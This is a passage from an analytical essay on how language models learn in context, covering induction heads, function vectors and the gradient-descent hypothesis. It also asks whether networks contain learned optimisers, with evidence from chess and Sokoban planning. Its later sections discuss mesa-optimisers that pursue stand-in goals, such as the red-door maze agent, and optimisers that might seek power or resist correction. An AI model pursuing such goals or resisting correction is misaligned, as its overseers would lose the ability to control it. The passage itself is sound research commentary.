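| Repetition, 10 | Llama-3 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repetition, 10 | InternLM2 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two classes, 10 | Llama-3 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two classes, 10 | InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
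| Word pairs, four classes, 20 | Llama-3 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four classes, 20 | InternLM2 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

In the Llama model, about ten heads account for most of the ability to learn the repetition task. Removing heads has a smaller effect on the easier word-pair task. InternLM2 still gets 89.1% of that task right with 3% of its heads removed, so other parts of the model can sometimes compensate.

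Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on standard language tasks. In the Llama model, removing 1% of the heads, all of them induction heads, reduced this benefit by 63.8% on SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the model without these induction heads did worse with ten examples than with none. On hate speech detection, however, removing induction heads from the Llama model reduced the benefit no more than removing random heads did.

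They then left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Accuracy on the pattern tasks fell about as much as when they disabled the heads completely, and in InternLM2 it usually fell further. They take this as evidence that the heads work by induction. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the letter tasks the block prevents a head at the final colon from attending to the labels of earlier examples, which almost any method of learning from labelled examples would need.

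Large models' induction heads may also depend on heads that small models lack. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling what it calls context matching heads made models less accurate at predicting sequences with hidden structure and made their induction heads worse at learning where to attend. Disabling random heads did much less damage.

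### Function vectors

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, another candidate. A function vector is a list of numbers inside the model that represents a task. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then ends with "big". A head that represents "give the opposite" can help produce "small", even though that word isn't in the prompt.

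To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt first recorded each head's average output $\bar a^t$ on normal prompts for task $t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short", and inserted the average output into the model while it read the shuffled prompt. A head's function-vector score is the resulting improvement,

$$S_{FV}(a)=f(\tilde p \mid a:=\bar a^t)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y],$$

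where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. They averaged this score over many tasks. The heads with the highest scores really do carry the task. Adding their combined outputs to the residual stream a third of the way through the model recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in nearly all of the models.

One study examined twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two properties are correlated, and a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

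This correlation can confound an ablation experiment. Like Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

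The loss measure gave a different ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. So the two standard measures of in-context learning depend partly on different heads, which makes the constant score less puzzling. (In the smallest models, neither kind of head affected the loss measure much more than random heads. This doesn't fit well with Olsson and colleagues' ablations of small models, but the two teams removed heads in different ways.)

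The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures how much they help with few-shot tasks, while an induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another, which prevents the most obvious circularity, but the two sets were similar.

The choice of tasks probably matters as well. Many of their tasks are like the "big" and "small" example, where the model can't get the answer by copying from the prompt and only has to recognise a relation it already knows. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label is always in the prompt, and the model has to work out when to use it. Induction heads should be more useful there, so both studies' conclusions may be correct for the tasks they used.

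Function-vector heads also develop later than induction heads. In the Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. The function-vector heads then grew gradually stronger until the end of training. Many of them started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suspect that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, much as one strategy helped another form in Singh and colleagues' small networks. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form. Some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, so that stage can't be necessary for all of them.

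Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis about induction heads may still be roughly right about the drop in loss, at least early in training, but it is probably wrong about few-shot learning in larger models when the model already knows the task. Function-vector heads also develop gradually, so no single phase change produces the full ability.

### Recognising a task and learning one

If large models mostly use examples to recognise familiar tasks, calling them meta-learners overstates what they do. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated recognising a familiar task from learning a new one by changing the labels in the prompt. The experiments used 16 classification datasets and three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

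To measure recognition, they kept natural labels such as "positive" and "negative" but assigned them to the examples at random. The prompt still indicates that the task is to judge sentiment, but the model can't learn anything from which label each example has. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1. They drew a new assignment of symbols to labels for every prompt because the models already associated some symbols with particular answers, such as "0" with negative.

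Recognition hardly improved with model size or with more examples. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 percentage points above chance. Learning improved strongly with both. Small models gained little from extra examples with arbitrary labels, but with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with arbitrary labels as with natural, correct ones. The largest LLaMA model improved in the same way but remained less accurate with arbitrary labels. Learning improved less on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

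So in-context learning in large models is more than recognition, at least by Pan and colleagues' definitions. But their definition of learning is fairly undemanding. A model that already separates positive from negative reviews only has to learn which of the two is labelled 0. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do this by mapping the examples back to concepts from its training, which they call an advanced form of task recognition. Kirsch and colleagues' scrambled images are a stricter test because the categories are new as well as the labels.

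*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more strongly tend to be worse at in-context learning. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) report that different attention heads specialise in each ability. In their account, recognition heads move the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and learning heads then turn it towards the correct one. If this holds up, a large transformer has at least two meta-learning mechanisms, rather than a single one that grows with size, and scale mainly improves the one that learns new mappings.

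### Does a prompt act like fine-tuning?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested whether language models learn from examples the way transformers trained on regression seemed to. They pointed out that the mathematical constructions don't show that pretraining on natural text produces the weights those constructions require.

The order of the examples in a prompt often affects a model's output, whereas order makes no difference in ordinary gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all the examples. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news classification dataset in ten different orders. Its output varied considerably, and more than the output of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two methods that can depend on order.

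This sensitivity to order rules out exact gradient descent on the whole set of examples. It is weaker evidence against approximate versions, because a learner that takes large steps in a single pass through the examples could also depend heavily on their order.

They then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples from each of four classification datasets. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared. Prompting was generally more accurate, and its top tokens overlapped less with those from fine-tuning than with those from prompting with the examples reordered. Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well. Its accuracy was 36% to 49% with eight examples and 65% to 75% with 512.

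The low agreement between prompting and fine-tuning is hard to interpret, because Shen and colleagues also found low agreement between most pairs of fine-tuned models when they varied the learning rate and training time. If two runs of gradient descent can differ this much, a difference between prompting and one of those runs doesn't show that prompting works by some other method.

The comparison may also have tested the wrong model. In the regression experiments, the transformer fits a small model inside its activations, but nobody knows where any such model would be in LLaMA. Searching every possible subset of weights was impractical, so Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole network or just the value matrix of one layer. They also object that the constructed query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while its real matrices are much denser. But rotating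 the coordinates of the residual stream, and the weights with them, can remove the zeros without changing what the construction computes, so density is weak evidence about which algorithm the weights implement.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis, and they admit that their version of it, which covers every model and every task, may be too strong. Their results undermine Dai and colleagues' broader claim that language models in effect fine-tune themselves on their prompts, but do not settle whether a model ever runs something like gradient descent on a small internal problem.

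### The same mechanisms in state-space and hybrid models

All of these models were transformers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) looked for function vectors in other pretrained language models with about 1 billion parameters. The study covered two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba-2, and two hybrids that combine state-space layers with attention. Hymba runs the two in parallel in every layer, while Zamba2 adds an occasional attention layer to a stack of Mamba-2 layers. The study also included transformers, which were small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

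All the models could learn from examples. On 17 tasks that involve retrieving stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, they behaved similarly. On 16 tasks that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech, Mamba-2 and Zamba2 gained very little from correct examples. But when the researchers consistently swapped the labels, so that knowledge from training would lead to the wrong answer, every model improved with examples, and the transformers gained the most as the number of examples grew. The ability to override familiar labels doesn't require attention, but it may require larger models or more varied text, since most small models of all designs had failed a similar test in Lee and colleagues' experiment with children's stories.

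The internal mechanisms differed more. Wang and colleagues added the average outputs of function-vector heads to prompts that contained no examples. This substantially improved accuracy on the retrieval tasks in the transformers, in Mamba and in the attention layers of the hybrids, but had little effect in Mamba-2. Removing the same heads from Mamba-2 hurt performance about as much as it did in other models, so the heads matter for some other reason. The researchers speculate that Mamba-2's many heads are each too small to represent a whole task.

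On the passage tasks, adding function vectors helped much less, and in Qwen2.5 it hurt performance. This supports the idea that function vectors mainly help a model recognise a relation it already knows. Wang and colleagues didn't test induction heads, so they can't say whether something like induction takes over on the other tasks.

The method was also designed for transformers. To apply it to state-space models, Wang and colleagues treated the parallel units of each layer as attention heads. The original Mamba has no such units, so they counted each whole layer as one head. Removing one "head" from Mamba removes far more of the network than removing one from Llama, so the percentages of heads removed are not directly comparable between the two models.

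A more basic problem is that different developers trained these models on different text, with different amounts of computation and different settings. If Llama learns better from examples than Mamba-2, the cause could be attention, a larger share of repetitive or list-like text, longer training or more careful tuning. Wang and colleagues say they had no control over these differences, and point out that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 differ internally even though they use similar attention layers. Lee and colleagues trained all their small models on the same text, but doing so is far more expensive for models with a billion parameters or more.

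Hybrids avoid part of this problem because both kinds of layer belong to the same network and train on the same text. Zamba2 has 192 attention heads and 2,368 Mamba-2 heads, yet its function-vector heads are mostly in the attention layers, so training seems to have developed this part of in-context learning mainly in attention. But the two kinds of head also differ in size and position in the network, so attention itself may not be the reason. The original Mamba learns from its context without attention, and results from hybrids don't show how readily such networks do so.

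## What the tendency can predict about learned optimisation in large models

Large language models learn from their prompts by several mechanisms, and researchers don't fully understand any of them at that scale. Anyone who treats the circuits in small transformers as a warning about large ones is relying on an inference, which usually runs like this:

1. Small transformers acquire in-context learning.
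2. In-context learning can be an optimisation process.
3. Large transformers will therefore contain learned optimisers.
4. These optimisers may pursue goals of their own.

The evidence for these statements comes from different kinds of network trained on different data. The prediction about large models also depends on an unsupported step from "can" to "will", so a reader could accept that in-context learning is sometimes optimisation and still reject the prediction.

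### Two uses of one word

Small transformers acquire in-context learning when their training data favour it, although they may lose it with further training. Several other architectures acquire it too. It is less clear that this learning involves optimisation.

Olsson and colleagues wrote that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers", in response to suspicions that mesa-optimisation was behind in-context learning. Within a year, von Oswald and colleagues reported that trained transformers become mesa-optimisers.

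The two statements are compatible because they use "mesa-optimiser" in different senses. Von Oswald and colleagues use it for a network that fits a model to the data in its context by gradient descent, within one pass through its layers. They also show how an induction head can be interpreted as a single gradient step. By their definition, the models in which Olsson and colleagues saw no mesa-optimisers may have contained many. Olsson and colleagues used the older meaning from the safety literature, an internal search guided by an objective, which the copying done by induction heads doesn't involve.

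The remark by Olsson and colleagues is weak evidence against optimisers, because they tested for induction heads and had no equivalent test for optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that such a test would be hard to devise, because researchers understand little of what happens inside neural networks and have no general, precise definition of an optimiser. Olsson and colleagues also called in-context learning an obvious way hidden optimisation could arise in future models, whether or not it does so now.

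They also raised a concern that doesn't depend on optimisation. A model that learns from its context may behave differently after a long text than after a short one, which makes it harder to predict. Even if the context only brings out an ability the model already had, that ability might be one nobody wanted.

### Does fitting data count as optimisation?

The gradient-descent paper started an argument on AI safety forums soon after it appeared. It described a network in which training had found an internal optimisation algorithm, though sceptics had argued that such an algorithm would be too inefficient, or too unnatural for a network, for training to find. One participant saw the result as strong evidence that mesa-optimisers exist in practice.

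Other participants replied that most of the danger associated with optimisers depends on what they optimise. A system that ranks its outputs by their predicted effects on the world might have reasons to seek power or resist correction, but a system that fits a line to ten points has none. One defender of the result largely agreed, accepting that these networks only improve the fit of an internal model to the data and that arguments against networks learning to pursue outcomes still held. Another participant thought it odd to reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that pursue power, since that would also exclude the gradient descent that trains networks.

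A further objection concerned the definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The trained transformers compute one fixed formula that happens to be the gradient of squared error, unlike a program that can take the gradient of any loss it is given. In the earlier example, with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, one gradient step on squared error predicted 3.0 for an input of 3. With absolute error, each example would contribute only the sign of its error times its input, so the weight would move to $0.1\times(1+2)=0.3$ and the prediction would be 0.9. A linear attention layer can't compute signs, so no change to its prompt or weights would make it compute this step for examples in general.

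It isn't clear, though, how flexible a circuit's loss must be for the circuit to count as learned optimisation. Someone asked whether a circuit would count if the prompt could switch it between three losses, and nobody had a clear cut-off. The question matters for language models because a prompt in ordinary words doesn't specify a loss, and *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* asks how GPT would determine one. If working out the objective is part of in-context learning, a circuit with one fixed loss can't fully explain it.

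Von Oswald joined the discussion and said he had tried to claim a mechanistic understanding only of transformers made of self-attention alone, on the simple problems in his paper. He added that he was still looking for a way to test the idea in pretrained models.

The result somewhat weakens the sceptics' case, because training can find at least one procedure that lowers an error step by step. But linear attention already performs most of a gradient step on squared error, so this procedure was unusually easy to learn. We can infer little from the result about how hard it would be for training to find a search over plans.

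### The conditions that Hubinger and colleagues proposed

Hubinger and colleagues asked which features of a task, training method and architecture would make learned optimisers more likely. They did not base their prediction on in-context learning.

| Condition | Expected effect on learned optimisers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Situations vary so much that most are new | More likely | Task |
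| Good behaviour is complicated, but a short search procedure can produce it | More likely | Task |
| The task involves predicting people, who often optimise | More likely | Task |
| Small improvements lead gradually to an optimiser | More likely | Training method and architecture |
| The network can represent a wide range of algorithms | More likely | Architecture |
| Training favours simple solutions | More likely | Training method and architecture |
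| Training penalises long computations | Less likely | Training method and architecture |
| The network can save results and use them later | More likely | Architecture |
| The designers have already built in a search | Less likely | Architecture |

Several of these conditions concern architecture, but they don't single out transformers. Hubinger and colleagues use recurrent networks as their example of both a design with access to many kinds of computation and one that can save intermediate results. A transformer computes each prediction in a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a search could take. It can get around this limit by storing results in its keys and values for later tokens, or by writing text and reading it back. The condition about predicting people fits language models well because of the text they train on, so it would apply equally to a state-space model trained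 on the same text.

Their argument about varied situations comes with a small formula. Suppose an environment has $N$ situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training has a budget of $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend the budget on tuning heuristics, which it has to spread over all $N$ situations. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on producing a network that does $x$ bits of optimisation itself in whichever situation it meets. The amount of optimisation that each situation receives is

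$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x ,$$

and the argument assumes that training arrives at the $x$ that makes this largest.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify $f$. If, for illustration, $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$, up to a maximum of $x=10$, where $f(x)$ uses the whole budget $P$.

| Number of situations | Best $x$ | Total per situation | Share done by the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
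| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 2% |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Architecture affects the result through $f$, and through a ceiling on $x$ that depends on how much the network can compute while running. If another design halved $f(x)$ to $x^2/2$, the network's share with ten situations would rise from 40% to 67%. In these terms, an architectural tendency towards learned optimisation means that $f$ is lower for transformers than for other networks. The formula gives no way to measure $f$, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it rests on questionable simplifications.

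The experiments with varied training data fit the formula in one respect, because transformers trained on more tasks relied less on stored answers and more on what they could work out from the context. But varied data favours networks that adapt while running, and search is only one way to adapt. A network can also handle new situations by using an induction head to copy the right label from the context.

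### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues made one prediction specific enough to check. They wrote that if someone could train an ordinary network to play chess well, the network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a hand-written tree search, but the paper examines the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. In one pass over a position, it assigns a probability to every legal move. Playing this way, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

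"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead should have some information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's top move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations for a single square with those from the altered position. Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of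 50% to 13%. Replacing those of the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head often carries information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. Setting the single attention weight linking those two destinations to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the destination of the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

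This is good evidence that Leela uses future moves to choose its present one, at least in hard puzzles. It isn't yet evidence of an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, although this depends heavily on the position. It's still unclear whether anything inside the network scores those sequences against an objective.

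Leela's training also matters, because its developers trained this version to reproduce the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run. A network that could carry out part of the search itself would therefore have an advantage. This may also explain why Leela's built-in search didn't remove the need for learned look-ahead, even though the condition about built-in search suggests that it would.

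### Planning without a transformer

Some of the clearest evidence of learned planning comes from a recurrent network. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent built from three recurrent convolutional layers, related to the LSTM. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning algorithm. The agent updates its internal state three times before each move.

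Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes with only 160 parameters to predict from the agent's activations, for each square of the grid, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes worked far better than probes given only the board, and their predictions across the whole grid formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

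The routes also changed as the agent computed. In one example, it started with a short route, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The agent extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. Bush and colleagues could steer what the agent did by altering the plans inside the network.

These plans emerged during training alongside the agent's ability to benefit from extra time to compute before acting. Taufeeque and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that agents of this kind do better with extra computation, but this alone couldn't show planning, since other mechanisms might also benefit from more time. Evaluation still has the weakest support of the three requirements, because it depends mostly on examples in which the agent appears to reject a bad route.

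The best-known example in a language model is rhyme. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhyming words before it starts the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed the candidate "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had learned to choose a final word and write a line that leads to it, which is a modest form of planning. The experiment doesn't show whether the model compares whole lines against an objective.

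### Does architecture or task predict it better?

Planning has appeared in a chess transformer, a recurrent Sokoban agent and a language model. Jenner and colleagues also cite Brinkmann and colleagues, who found an interpretable reasoning algorithm in a small transformer trained to find paths through trees. The networks have little in common, but in every task the best current choice depends on what comes later. Cruz found that even within one network, look-ahead varies greatly with the board position.

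Transformers don't always learn a general algorithm when one would work. Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks can do arithmetic with separate heuristics instead. So the task seems a better guide than the architecture to where planning appears.

However, the comparison is not fair, because researchers looked for planning in games already associated with it, and Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that were likely to need it. The case that the task matters would be stronger if someone had searched as hard in a network that classifies photographs and found no planning. A proper test would train transformers and recurrent networks of similar size on the same planning task, then on a task that needs no planning, and look for planning inside all of them.

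Architecture seems to influence the form planning takes. The Sokoban agent builds its plan square by square in a memory laid out like the board. Leela moves information between squares with attention heads, some of which follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. The amount of computation available also matters, since Sokoban agents perform better with repeated updates before each move. This fits the condition about saving and reusing results better than it fits any special property of attention.

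Large language models first learn to predict text. Many then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which developers reward chains of reasoning that succeed. If the task is the better guide, this change of task should make learned search more likely. Experiments on small transformers trained only on text can't show how much more likely. Some of the search may also take place in the text the model writes, outside the single forward pass that circuit studies analyse.

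### From an optimiser to a goal of its own

If a large model does contain a learned optimiser, the optimiser's objective might still match what the developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues see reason to doubt this, because training scores a network on what it does on the training data, and many different internal objectives can produce behaviour that scores well.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks red things may skilfully find its way to one of those objects instead of a door. They expect such stand-in objectives to be common in complex environments, because they are often simpler than the true objective and the network doesn't have to infer what leads to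 reward.

This argument applies only to systems with an objective about outcomes. The regression networks can fit the wrong model to their data, as they did when they paired unrelated tokens, but that doesn't mean they have a goal. The Sokoban agent comes closer, because its plans describe where boxes will end up. To find out what it is aiming for, researchers would have to test it on levels that break a regularity in the training levels, as with the red doors, and see where its plans lead.

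People disagree about which motivation training produces, even in capable systems that clearly act on some motivation. According to an essay from Redwood Research, some people expect powerful AIs to pursue reward for its own sake, others expect a patchwork of habits that depend on the situation, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. People justify each prediction in the same way, by arguing that an AI with that motivation would do well in reinforcement learning. Finding an optimiser inside a model wouldn't show which prediction is right.

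An optimiser's objective also matters only if the optimiser controls what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's look-ahead often doesn't control the network's final move. For each layer, they removed the contributions of all later layers to see which move the network would make at that point. In 8,648 puzzles from their filtered set, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions, according to the three tests that Jenner and colleagues had used.

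The final layers tended to replace sacrifices and checks with quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues think the network has learned a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. When they changed the activations after a late layer to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had "forgotten". The training objective did not cause these errors. When they ran the search that generates training targets on the same positions, it gave the right move 93.1% of its weight on average.

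The steering result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because in a general set of puzzles the same intervention also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. A push towards aggressive play will help with puzzles full of sacrifices whether or not it releases a solution that the network had already computed. But the broader finding doesn't depend on steering, since an earlier layer had the right move and the network still played a different one. A learned planner can share a network with heuristics that override it. The network's moves therefore can't be reliably predicted from the planner alone, and they can understate what the network is able to compute.

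### What a useful forecast would specify

The prediction that large transformers will contain learned optimisers is too vague to test without a definition of "optimiser". If the word means any process that fits a model to the context, the prediction is already close to true, at least for transformers trained on regression. If an optimiser must have an explicit objective about outcomes in the world, almost none of the evidence from small attention-only models is relevant to the prediction.

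A useful forecast would therefore specify a mechanism and describe what its parts do. For a learned search, the parts might be at least two candidate plans, a score for each, and a later step that picks the better-scoring plan. The forecast would also specify a range of model sizes, since few-shot learning in larger models depends more on function-vector heads and less on induction heads. It would specify the training stage too, because induction heads form early, function-vector heads form later, and some forms of in-context learning disappear if training continues. A forecast could be false of a model that has only been trained to predict text but true of the same model after reinforcement learning.

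One testable forecast is that most transformers with 5 to 10 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, will solve unfamiliar route-finding puzzles in a single pass by representing two or more complete routes and comparing their lengths. Researchers could test this by finding where a model represents the lengths of two routes and swapping them. If the forecast is right, the model should switch to the other route. The forecast is wrong if most of the models solve the puzzles but swapping the lengths changes their choices no more often than random edits of the same size.

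The forecast would be a claim about architecture only if it also included the prediction that state-space models trained on the same text, and equally good at the puzzles, use such a search less often than transformers do.

Researchers would also need to know that their method can detect a search when there is one. They could first try it on a network of similar size with a search built in by hand. If the method missed that search, finding nothing in the other models would be very little evidence that they don't search.
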